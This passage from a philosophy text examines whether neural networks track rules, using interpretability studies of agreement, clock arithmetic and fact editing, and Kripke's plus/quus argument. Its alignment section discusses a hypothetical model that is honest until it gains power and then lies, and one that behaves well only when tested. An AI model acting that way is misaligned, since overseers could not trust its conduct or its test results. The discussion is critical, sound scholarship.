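However, the network may not use that information. In the invented Network 1, for example, a probe could tell the two sentences about the Eiffel Tower apart by the second number in their encodings, which has no effect on the network's answer. Millière and Buckner (2026) call this kind of evidence "merely correlational" in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

To find out what a network uses, researchers intervene by changing some of its activations partway through a run and checking how the output changes. They may replace a unit's value with its average over many inputs, which removes what the unit encoded about the current input. If that ruins the answer, the answer depended on the unit. Or they may copy in the unit's value from a different input. If the answer switches to the one that fits that input, the unit carries information that distinguishes the two inputs.

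Researchers have to repeat such tests on many cases that fit the pattern and on some that do not, because an effect on one sentence does not establish causal systematicity.

### Subject-verb agreement

An English verb agrees with its subject, even when another noun is closer. After "The keys to the cabinet", a network that relied on the nearest noun would predict "is" instead of "are". Researchers therefore compare the probabilities a model gives to the two verbs. Modern language models do well on such tests, and Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025) that makes memorization an unlikely explanation. Models trained only on text in which the verb directly follows its subject still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated them.

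Probes can read the subject's grammatical number from a model's activations, and Lasri and colleagues showed in 2022 that at least one model uses this information. When they erased it, the model became worse at subject-verb agreement. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced how this information gets from subject to verb in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They found a circuit, or set of parts that together produce a behavior. It has 18 units and one attention head, a component that copies information from one word's position to another's. Ten of the units respond strongly to plural nouns at the subject's position. The head copies this information to the place where the verb is due, and the other eight units raise or lower the scores of the verb forms.

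Yao and colleagues measured the model's preference for the right verb form as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the wrong form. On sentences like "The key to the cabinet", this averaged 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1. When they set the circuit's parts to their average values, it fell to 0.76, or about 2 to 1. When they copied in the values from the matching sentence about "the keys", it fell to −2.29, or about 10 to 1 in favor of the wrong form.

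The researchers found the circuit using only sentences with a phrase like "to the cabinet" between the subject and the verb. The same parts had similar effects when a relative clause separated the two, and in sentences taken from Wikipedia. The effects were a little weaker when nothing separated them, and the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb. The circuit accounts for only about four-fifths of the model's preference, and a second attention head carries some of the same signal. Still, this comes close to causal systematicity relative to the pattern of agreement, since one small set of parts controls the verb in several kinds of sentence.

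The last step involves memory. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, note that "go" and "goes" are separate entries in the vocabulary of the Pythia models, and that their code numbers (564 and 4566) don't show that they are related. A model must therefore store hundreds of pairs of verb forms and combine them with a general signal for number. This sometimes goes wrong for improbable verbs. After "The dogs that the cat sees", the smallest Pythia model gave "shoots" a slightly higher probability than "shoot".

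Interventions can help with Quine's problem of rules that agree about every sentence. For example, one rule gives singular subjects singular verbs and plural subjects plural verbs. Another makes the verb plural if the subject carries a plural mark, and singular otherwise. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the models are closer to the second rule. They used a program that breaks activation vectors into features, each of which tends to correspond to a recognizable property. When they removed the "plural" features from plural nouns, the smallest Pythia model switched to singular verbs. The "singular" features had much less influence, and two larger models gave similar results. The subject units in Yao and colleagues' circuit also fit the second rule, since they respond to singular nouns about as weakly as to words that are not nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found more features marking plural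 nouns than actually affected the verb, so a probe alone would have been misleading about the mechanism.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends this kind of experiment to models from four families. It identifies a single axis for grammatical number in a model's activation space, and flipping a vector's component along that axis switches the verb between singular and plural.

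The mechanism can change while the behavior stays the same. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2 percent of its training and remained good at it. Two attention heads carried most of the signal early on, but a different one later took over. The number of subject units needed to produce half of the effect fell from about 555 to about 31. Yao and colleagues also examined ten training runs of a smaller model, and none ended with the same three leading heads it had early in training.

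### Adding on a clock by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete mechanism for addition on a clock. The researchers trained a small network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums on a clock with 113 hours. Like Manir and Rupa's network, it memorized these sums first and generalized much later, after about 10,000 rounds of training.

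Its method is easiest to follow on a seven-hour clock, where 5 + 4 = 2. Each number corresponds to a turn around a circle, with one hour equal to a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4 degrees. So 5 is a turn of 257.1 degrees, 4 is a turn of 205.7 degrees, and together they make 462.9 degrees. Since a full turn of 360 degrees leads back to the starting point, the result is the same as a turn of 102.9 degrees, or two hours, without any need to divide by seven and keep the remainder.

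A network works with lists of numbers and has no dial to turn, so it encodes $a$ by the coordinates of a point on the circle, $\cos\theta_a$ and $\sin\theta_a$, where $\theta_a$ is the angle for $a$. It can then find the coordinates of the combined turn by multiplying and adding:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

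For each possible answer $c$, the last step in effect turns back by $c$ hours and measures how close the result is to the starting point. The score is $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which is 1, its maximum, only for the right answer.

On a single circle, the numbers next to the right answer also score fairly well. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles, with an hour being a different fraction of a turn on each. If an hour is one-seventh of a turn on one circle and two-sevenths on another, the scores for 5 + 4 are as follows.

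| Possible answer | Score on the first circle | Score on the second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With the second circle, the right answer's lead over its nearest rival grows from 0.38 to 1.60. The 113-hour network used five circles.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's computations. When they removed everything from the final scores except the contributions of the five circles, the network's error fell by 70 percent. Removing any one of the five clearly increased the error. They also replaced the values of 433 of the network's 512 units with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

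This is about as clear a case of causal systematicity as anyone has found. The five circles are parallel calculations, and each one handles every sum rather than a fifth of them.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which networks with different designs and training settings learned different circuits for modular addition, and proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies them. How similar two circuits look depends partly on how abstractly one describes them.

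What researchers find in a network also depends on how they analyze it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply on a clock seemed to use every possible frequency at once, with no simple structure, because researchers had analyzed them with a tool suited to addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition, much as one can multiply powers of the same number by adding their exponents. On a seven-hour clock, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock.) The networks' structure looks simple when researchers analyze it in terms of these exponents.

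### Addition in large models

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and the mechanisms researchers have found inside them are less tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied problems such as 226 − 68 in four models, with numbers up to 1,000 in the main one, Llama 3 8B. In that model, about 200 units in each later layer, or 1.5 percent of the layer's units, were enough for nearly all of its performance. Most of these units respond to simple patterns. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Each unit makes the right answer, 158, only a little more likely, but together they can give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

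In one test, researchers switched off all of a model's units that responded to one kind of pattern. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems, partly because each answer depends on several patterns.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a similar division of labor in the language model Claude 3.5. When it adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92, while others compute its last digit, 5, and its last two digits, 95. The model combines these results to produce the answer.

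A bag of heuristics is not causally systematic relative to addition as a whole, because different sums depend on different sets of units. It could be systematic relative to narrower patterns, such as having an answer between 150 and 180, but only imperfectly, since some units failed to respond to problems that matched their pattern. The model therefore conforms to the rule of addition on most problems in the tested range largely by tracking many narrower rules. It still differs from a lookup table, because each narrow rule covers many sums, including some that may not have been in the training data.

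The whole bag should not count as one inner structure that responds to addition just because its parts together give the right answers. By that standard, a lookup table would count too, and Davies's requirement of a shared mechanism would exclude nothing. However, researchers may have missed a simpler description of the bag. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the units by patterns that people find easy to recognize, and multiplication on a clock also looked disordered until someone analyzed it differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that many language models have wave-like codes for numbers, of the kind that rotation requires. A more unified account is therefore still possible, though such codes do not show that the models add by rotating.

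Large models seem to use shared mechanisms to solve the same problem in different forms. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models arithmetic problems in symbols, in Python code and in words. Many of the same units mattered in all three forms. For problems that Llama 3 8B solved in code or words but failed in symbols, the researchers then copied the values of the shared units from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the same number of randomly chosen units corrected almost none.

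Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state. However, they copied the values from the later half of the model, where some units directly raise the scores of particular answers, and the successful run had already reached the right answer. The copied values may have carried that answer across without showing that both forms go through the same calculation. Only 54 percent of the shared units for addition fell into exactly the same pattern categories in all three forms, and fewer than 25 percent did for the other operations. *Assign and Add* (2026) offers some evidence of sharing in a simpler setting. It describes a small model that appears to use one addition circuit whether a problem contains plain numbers or letters that stand for them.

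A mechanism can also be general but inexact. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. In a smaller sum, such as 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digit depends on the carry from the tens and units. The tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so together they are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activation vectors vary smoothly with this total, rather than encoding only the carry. They propose that the model estimates the total with some random error and then rounds down. A total of 0.98 could easily be estimated as 1.01, which would make the digit one too high. The model's mistakes are indeed concentrated where the total is close to a whole number.

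If this account is right, the same mechanism could handle many columns and still get some of them wrong, because causal systematicity concerns how a system produces its answers and doesn't guarantee that they are all correct. However, the evidence comes mostly from probes. Probes could often find the right digit in an activation vector even when the model produced a wrong one, so the model evidently does not use everything a probe can detect.

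### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's evidence for shared mechanisms came from experiments in which researchers edit a fact in a model. The best known is in "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They first looked for the parts a model relies on to recall a fact. Given a prompt about where a landmark is, they scrambled the encoding of the landmark's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last word of the name often brought the answer back. They then altered the weights of one of these layers to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

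The change also affected sentences other than the one they had used. Across a large set of such edits in GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one for about 96 percent of paraphrases. We would expect one alteration to change the answers to many sentences if those sentences shared a mechanism. But the paraphrases for each edit all named the same subject, so a mechanism that responded only to the words "Eiffel Tower" could also produce this result. Meng and colleagues also noted that their edits worked in only one direction, so getting the model to name the Eiffel Tower as a landmark in Rome would take a separate edit.

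Later experiments tested whether edited models also updated facts that follow from the edit. For example, a model edited to name a new British prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that edited models could often repeat the new fact but failed on questions that used it as one step in the reasoning. Roi Cohen and colleagues reported similar failures that year in "Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models".

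These failures suggest that an edited fact is fairly insulated from the rest of what the model does, but they don't show that the original fact was. During training, a model may store a fact in several forms that support different uses, and an edit may change only one of them. Beckmann and Queloz describe such parallel routes in Claude 3.5. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make several sports more likely, while the name separately favors basketball and suppresses the alternatives.

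A successful edit also doesn't reliably show where a fact was stored. In "Does Localization Inform Editing?" (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues compared the layers that seemed most important when they restored activations with the layers where edits worked best. Knowing the first was almost no help in predicting the second, and edits often succeeded in layers that had seemed unimportant. A successful edit therefore shows that a change in that place can control the answer, but the change may work by adding a mechanism that overrides the old one. In that case it is little evidence of how the model recalled the fact before. The evidence for causal systematicity is thus weaker here than for agreement, where researchers left the weights alone and changed only activations the model had produced.

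### When several mechanisms share the work

Beckmann and Queloz argue that such mixtures are normal in language models. Training does little to limit how many mechanisms a model develops for a task, so it ends up with what they call a "motley mix" of memorized passages, crude shortcuts and general procedures, all running in parallel. They count the five circles for clock addition as a small example. But all five circles serve the same rule, so a network that uses them together can still be said to track addition.

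It is harder to say what a network tracks when its mechanisms follow different rules, as they did partway through the training of the 113-hour network. Nanda and colleagues found that it had memorized its training sums by about round 1,400 and then gradually developed the rotation mechanism over the next 8,000 rounds. The score on unseen sums jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its stored answers. During those 8,000 rounds, stored answers and rotation both contributed to its answers on the same training sums. There is no simple yes or no answer to whether the network tracked addition at that stage, but we can ask how much each mechanism contributed.

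A network can also switch between mechanisms as circumstances change. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a network trained to produce legal moves in the board game Othello, which keeps an internal record of the board. When researchers altered the record, the network made moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using the record. But it seemed to depend on the record less near the end of a game. The researchers suspected that simpler cues were enough by then. The network may therefore track the rules of Othello for most of the game but not for the last few moves.

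A model can contain a general mechanism for applying a rule and still give answers determined by other mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz report research on models with a circuit that checks whether an argument is valid by its form. Other mechanisms, which respond to whether the argument's statements are plausible, can override this circuit. The models were more likely to accept a valid argument that apples are fruits than an equally valid one concluding that some apples are institutions. If plausibility determines a model's answer to the second argument, the model isn't tracking validity in that case, since tracking a rule means giving the right outputs because of a structure like this circuit. A probe or a well-chosen intervention might still find the circuit working normally.

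## Which rule has been learned

Researchers who look inside a network for a rule usually have one in mind already, such as addition or subject-verb agreement. But any finite record of answers also fits infinitely many other rules, which match the expected one on those answers and differ from it on other cases. Saul Kripke based a famous argument on this observation in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*), and some philosophers think he misread Wittgenstein.

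### Plus and quus

Suppose that Anna has never added a number as large as 57. (Kripke chose 57 for convenience, but everyone has some number that they have never reached.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic then suggests that she should have said 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

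Kripke admits that the suggestion is crazy, but Anna ought to be able to say what is wrong with it. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out in detail, goes roughly like this:

1. Every sum that Anna has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus.
2. If she meant plus and not quus, some fact about her must make this true.
3. That fact must determine the right answer to sums she has never considered, and must show why 125 is a justified answer and not a shot in the dark.
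4. Nothing in her past behavior or in her mind does this.
5. Therefore no fact makes it true that she meant plus.

The skeptic can make the same argument tomorrow about what Anna means today, and can make it about any other word. "Green", for example, might always have meant grue, which is true of things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. It would follow that nobody ever means anything, a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable".

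The fourth step is the one to resist, and Anna might try by replying that she learned a method for adding, not a list of sums. The method was to count out two heaps, push them together and count the lot. Kripke's skeptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two heaps had 57 or more things, in which case the result is 5. Any instruction Anna gave herself can be reinterpreted in this way, so her reply leads to the same regress that made definitions fail.

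The skeptic is asking what makes it true that Anna means plus, not how an observer who has heard only some of her answers could find out. The observer's ignorance wouldn't show that there is no fact about what she means, just as a coin under a sofa has one side up even if nobody can see which. The skeptic therefore allows Anna perfect memory and complete knowledge of her own mind and behavior. If she still can't point to a suitable fact, the skeptic concludes that there isn't one.

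### What could make it plus

Many philosophers look for the fact in Anna's dispositions, or how she would answer if asked. She was disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 before the question came up, so she did not mean quus. But her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and the skeptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there, so Anna may also have dispositions about sums she will never reach. Paul Boghossian rejected the comparison. A glass on Alpha Centauri would still be an ordinary glass, but Anna might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers, and what she would do with that brain tells us little about her as she is.

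People are also disposed to make mistakes. A pupil who always forgets to carry is disposed to answer 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions fix meaning, this pupil means addition without carrying by "plus", and 28 is correct. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only the answers that people give stably in normal conditions, without interference from things like drink or exhaustion. Reiland reports two objections in *Rule-Following II* (2024). First, if Anna means something like quus, she consistently makes mistakes when adding large numbers, and it is hard to define normal conditions that exclude these mistakes without assuming what she means. Second, it is unclear why only careful answers should fix the meaning, since careless ones express dispositions too.

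Kripke adds that a disposition concerns what Anna will do, while meaning plus concerns what she should do. The pupil, for example, will write 28 but should write 38. Reiland finds this argument convincing for words, because people use words deliberately and the meaning of a word has to guide them, but denies that it applies to the basic ways in which a mind represents things, since nobody represents things in these ways on purpose. If this is right, dispositions cannot explain what it is to follow a rule, but they may still help to explain what it is to track one.

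Another answer is that plus is simpler than quus, which gives an outside observer good reason to think that Anna means plus. Kripke objects that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what Anna means only if there is a fact about what she means. Anna also doesn't work out what she means by looking for the simplest explanation of her past answers. And what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. Goodman, who invented "grue", pointed out that someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date, green afterwards) would have to mention a date to define "green".

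David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of the words people have for them. Cases of adding are really alike, while "quadding is worse by a disjunction". On his view, when everything about Anna fits both rules, she means the more natural one, and its naturalness is part of what makes it true that she means plus. Lewis therefore avoids Kripke's objection to simplicity. Boghossian doubts that a notion designed for physical properties such as electric charge also ranks mathematical functions. Others object that Anna never consults facts about naturalness, so they can't guide her. Lewis also claims that nothing in Anna amounts to an intention to treat large numbers differently from small ones, and we can check a claim of that sort in a machine.

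In his own answer, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about Anna. We say that she means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre. The practice is useful because anyone buying five apples needs to know which grocers count as they do. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, objects that the community does no better than the lone speaker, because all its members together have done only finitely many sums, and some version of quus fits all of those sums. Boghossian adds that if there are no facts about what accords with a rule, there is no fact about whether we are applying the community's test to Anna correctly.

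Some philosophers conclude that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that can't be explained in other terms. Kripke called this desperate, though he gave little argument against it. Ruth Millikan instead appeals to what a capacity is for, and Philip Pettit appeals to how creatures could have come to follow rules.

### What changes for a trained network

Some of these problems are easier to solve with a trained network. Anna gets tired and learns from each question, but researchers can copy a network's weights and give each copy a different sum, so that every answer comes from the same state. If the network accepts only a limited range of inputs, they may be able to try them all. The 113-hour clock has only 12,769 possible sums, so a network that gets them all right can't be following a quus-like rule that gives a wrong answer to any of them.

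Over a larger range, the mechanism can settle what a list of answers leaves open. Imagine two networks that take whole numbers from 0 to 999. One has a single unit, which computes $x + y$. The other computes quus, so it has to detect numbers of 57 or more. Two units are enough to do this for $x$:

$$s_x = \max(0,\, x-56) - \max(0,\, x-57)$$

This is 0 for every whole number up to 56 and 1 for every larger one. With two more units for $y$, and $s = s_x + s_y$, the output is

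$$\max(0,\; x + y - 2000s) + 5\,\bigl(s - \max(0,\, s-1)\bigr)$$

For 20 and 30, $s$ is 0 and the output is 50. For 68 and 57, $s$ is 2, which makes the first part 0 and the second part 5. As long as both numbers are below 57, the four detecting units output zero and the two networks give the same answers. But the quus network's weights contain the constants −56 and −57, and the addition network's weights contain nothing like them. Switching off the detectors makes the quus network answer 125 for 68 + 57. The difference between the networks existed before anyone asked for that sum, so Lewis's claim that nothing treats large numbers differently is true of the addition network and false of the quus network.

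Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes models that use different procedures for variants of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary. Researchers have also switched off one part of a model and found that other parts then performed its function, so if switching off a part changes nothing, that doesn't prove the part was unused.

Kripke thought that the same problem arises for machines. A machine is finite, so it can't add every pair of numbers, and it can also break down. If a wire melts and an adding machine starts to answer 5, an engineer will call it a broken adder, but someone else could call it a quus machine that is working correctly. The physical facts fit both descriptions. According to Kripke, the engineer is right only because of what the designer intended, and a designer's intention is the kind of fact that the skeptic asked about.

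A network's stored weights help engineers identify hardware faults. If a chip gives 5 for 68 + 57, they can run the same weights on other chips, get 125 and conclude that the first chip is faulty. A determined skeptic will ask what makes it true that the other chips multiply rather than do something that has only resembled multiplying so far, and no inspection will end such questions. But these questions are no more pressing for networks than for other machines.

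Inspecting a model's weights does not settle whether they contain a mistake. On Wen and colleagues' account, Qwen3-4B estimates the carry, with some random error, and then rounds down. We could say that it adds and occasionally makes mistakes, or that it follows a different rule, "estimate and round", correctly every time. Both descriptions fit the mechanism, and the wrong sums are mistakes because people use the model to add.

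A mechanism can therefore exclude quus, or any other rule that would need a branch the network lacks, but only within the range of inputs the network can take. We can then say that the network tracks addition over that range, but not that it follows the rule, because the mechanism does not make plus the rule the network ought to compute. The mechanism is also harder to read in a large model than in an invented network with a handful of units, so *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues for combining mechanistic tools with severe tests of behavior in many contexts.

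### Sums longer than the training sums

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) compare a model's training examples to Anna's past sums. They argue that a good score on a finite test, even an out-of-distribution one, doesn't establish that a model has learned a rule, because the test only adds more cases to the list of examples. In one experiment, they trained each model on 50,000 sums of numbers up to a fixed length, then tested it on longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

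| Model and longest training numbers | What the model received | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, 6 digits | Text only | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Text only | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Text only | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Text only | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Text and extra codes for whole numbers | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
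| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Text and a label for each digit's column | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

These models evidently learned something narrower than addition. The column labels helped most with the longest sums, although they contain nothing about carrying, so part of the difficulty was probably lining up the digits. Barman and colleagues concede that the experiment doesn't fully separate trouble with encoding long numbers from trouble with adding them. But better encoding was not enough to make the model add long numbers correctly. After training with the extra codes, a probe could find the last digit of a sum in Llama-3.2-1B's activations 85 percent of the time, up from 13 percent, but the model still got almost none of the longest sums right.

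The failures are ordinary evidence about what certain models learned. They give no particular support to Kripke's skeptic, whose argument would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake.

Barman and colleagues propose that evaluators should test for abstraction and recursion. Abstraction here means replacing specific numbers with variables to get a general formula. They gave ten models 214 school word problems, such as one about Janet, who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Each model had to write a formula for her income, $(a-b-c)d$, and then apply it to a problem of the same form about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6 and 90.2 percent when they solved the new problems directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 percent when they used their own formulas.

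When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, the scores with formulas fell to 43.5 and 30.4 percent. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3 to 2.3 percent, although more than 85 percent of its formulas were right. Much of this decline seems to come from arithmetic rather than abstraction. Qwen3-32B scored 45.3 percent on these problems when given the same labeled quantities but no formula, slightly better than with one.

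Recursion means repeatedly applying a procedure to its own result. The researchers explained column addition in the prompt (add the last digit of each number and the carry, write down a digit, remove the last digits, and repeat) and asked the models to record every step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 to 39 percent and Llama-3.1-70B's from 82 percent to zero.

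Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct written steps. Asked for 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote steps that lead to 100,000 and then gave the right answer, 96,460. Across sums of all lengths, the carries it wrote were right about half the time, no better than if it had always written the same digit. The model must have reached most of its correct sums in some other way, so it conformed to addition without using the rule it wrote out.

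Barman and colleagues tested only models with openly available weights, the largest of which were Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, and Qwen3-32B, from 2025. They tested no current frontier models, gave no model a calculator, and switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning in the tests of abstraction and recursion. The results therefore do not show whether frontier models fail in the same way. Barman and colleagues accept that tools or training on intermediate steps may extend the range. A model that can write and run a short program can add numbers of any practical length, though the program does the adding.

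Their general argument also applies to their own tests. A model could pass every test of abstraction and recursion and still depart from the rule on the next problem. No finite test can rule this out, but passing these tests would exclude many narrower rules that an ordinary benchmark cannot.

### Whether underdetermination makes alignment impossible

The philosopher Marcus Arvan goes much further in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He claims to have proved that alignment, or getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values, is "a fool's errand". A model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence from before that date fits both rules. (The date has passed, but a later one would work as well.)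 Since infinitely many rules of the second kind fit any set of test results, Arvan concludes that nobody can tell until it is too late whether a model will misbehave.

Unlike Kripke's skeptic, who denies that there is a fact about which rule Anna means, Arvan assumes that there is a fact about what the model has learned and denies that observers can discover it. This is much closer to the old problem of induction, which affects every prediction. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, begins with the example of gravity. Everything we have seen of gravity fits the theory that it will stop in 2030, and there is a similar theory for every other future year. A colleague who has been honest for thirty years may likewise be honest only until retirement. We still have good reasons to rely on gravity and to trust some colleagues.

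The number of alternatives doesn't show how likely they are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that a model will turn dishonest in its first year, 1 in 400 in its second, 1 in 800 in its third, and so on forever. There are infinitely many possibilities, but their chances add up to only 1 in 100. The right total might be far higher. We can't work it out from underdetermination alone, because it depends on how engineers trained the model, how it behaves and what they find inside it.

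The person who raised the example of gravity thinks AI is different, because we can usually trust the simplest explanation in nature, but training can have complicated effects that nobody intended. Arvan adds that models can recognize tests, and that no test has put a model in real control of critical infrastructure. These worries are serious, and researchers can investigate them. A model that behaves well in tests may have learned to behave well when it is being tested, much as the program for recognizing horses learned to respond to a line of text. But these are specific reasons to expect a specific failure, and they would be just as strong if only two rules fitted the data.

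Arvan thinks that looking inside the model can't help, because researchers observe it in only a tiny share of the situations it could face. The invented quus network shows why this is wrong in principle. Its detectors are in the weights even if no sum so far has activated them. If a model's honesty depends on the date or on how much power it has, something in its weights must make the difference. Finding that in a model with billions of weights may be beyond current methods, but no proof about finite evidence shows it is impossible.

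Engineers can also sometimes prove what no set of tests could establish. A participant in the LessWrong discussion cites a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium chip, which led to a $475 million recall in 1994. Nobody could test every possible division in a lifetime, so Intel turned to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design. According to the participant, Intel has not needed another major recall for a design error since. The example shows that we can sometimes be sure about untested cases, but it is less reassuring about alignment because honesty, unlike division, has no exact definition.

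Arvan allows that police, armies and social practices can keep people's behavior adequately aligned, and proposes similar methods for AI. But infinitely many rules also fit any person's past behavior, so if those methods make people reliable enough, underdetermination can't rule out reliable AI. Still, people share a biology and much of their upbringing, which gives us some reason to expect strangers to act in new situations as we would. That reason is weaker for a model, and tests and inspection have to make up for it.

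### Learning from shared practice

Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, agree that no instruction fixes every detail of its own application, but they think this can help engineers. In their view, people are "inherently misaligned" too, and shared training and group membership keep them aligned. They discuss Wittgenstein's example of the order "leave the room and don't leave the room", which someone who had learned a suitable use for it could obey by letting their mind wander.

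Suppose engineers tell a machine to store as many oranges as it can, and it squeezes them. The engineers can add an exception that forbids squeezing, or try to list everything they care about, but neither the exceptions nor the list would ever be complete. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya would instead train the machine on examples of people carrying out commands in many situations, together with information about those people's psychological, social and cultural backgrounds. The machine could also try things itself and receive approval or disapproval without explanation. Alternatively, engineers could build different systems for people with different backgrounds.

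The proposal is sensible, but Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya do not test it. They also hold that machines process symbols mechanically and can't improvise in new situations as people do. This fits hand-written programs better than language models, which learn from text full of jokes, hints and loose talk. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya judge alignment by performance and set inner states aside, so they would have to treat the plus network and the quus network as equally well aligned until someone entered a number above 56, even though reading the weights would reveal the difference sooner.

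Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya acknowledge that shared practice can also fail to settle a case. They imagine a chess tournament with a limit of one minute per move, in which a player knocks over some pieces and has to put them back. Neither the rules nor past games settle whether the time spent replacing the pieces counts toward the minute. People can argue about the case, make a decision and change that decision later if it works badly. Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker remains open to correction by other people, while a model in a test is judged only against a fixed record of past judgments. A model whose weights no longer change can take a new decision about a rule into account only if people tell it about the decision or train it again.

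## How training might fix a rule

Inspecting a network can show which function it computes, but not which function it ought to compute. A pupil sets herself a standard by trying to add, but trying to follow a rule seems to require some idea of what the rule is, and most people can't state the rules of their own language. So philosophers have asked what could make a creature answerable to a rule it has never formulated. They look to the creature's history, though they disagree about whether trainers, natural selection or mutual correction matters most.

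### Trainers who hold the rule

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars started from a puzzle about learning to speak. Suppose that learning a language means learning to obey its rules, and that a child has to understand a rule before obeying it. A rule for using the word "red" is a sentence about the word "red", so the child would first need a language for talking about words. The child would have had to learn the rules of that language too, which leads to a regress. We could stop the regress by saying that the child's words merely happen to fit the rules, but then the rules play no part in explaining what the child says.

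Sellars used the honeybee's dance as an example of behavior that fits a pattern neither by intention nor by coincidence. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle between its dance and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. Bees dance this way now because earlier bees that did so brought their hives more food. The whole pattern therefore helps to explain each turn of the dance, although no bee has it in mind.

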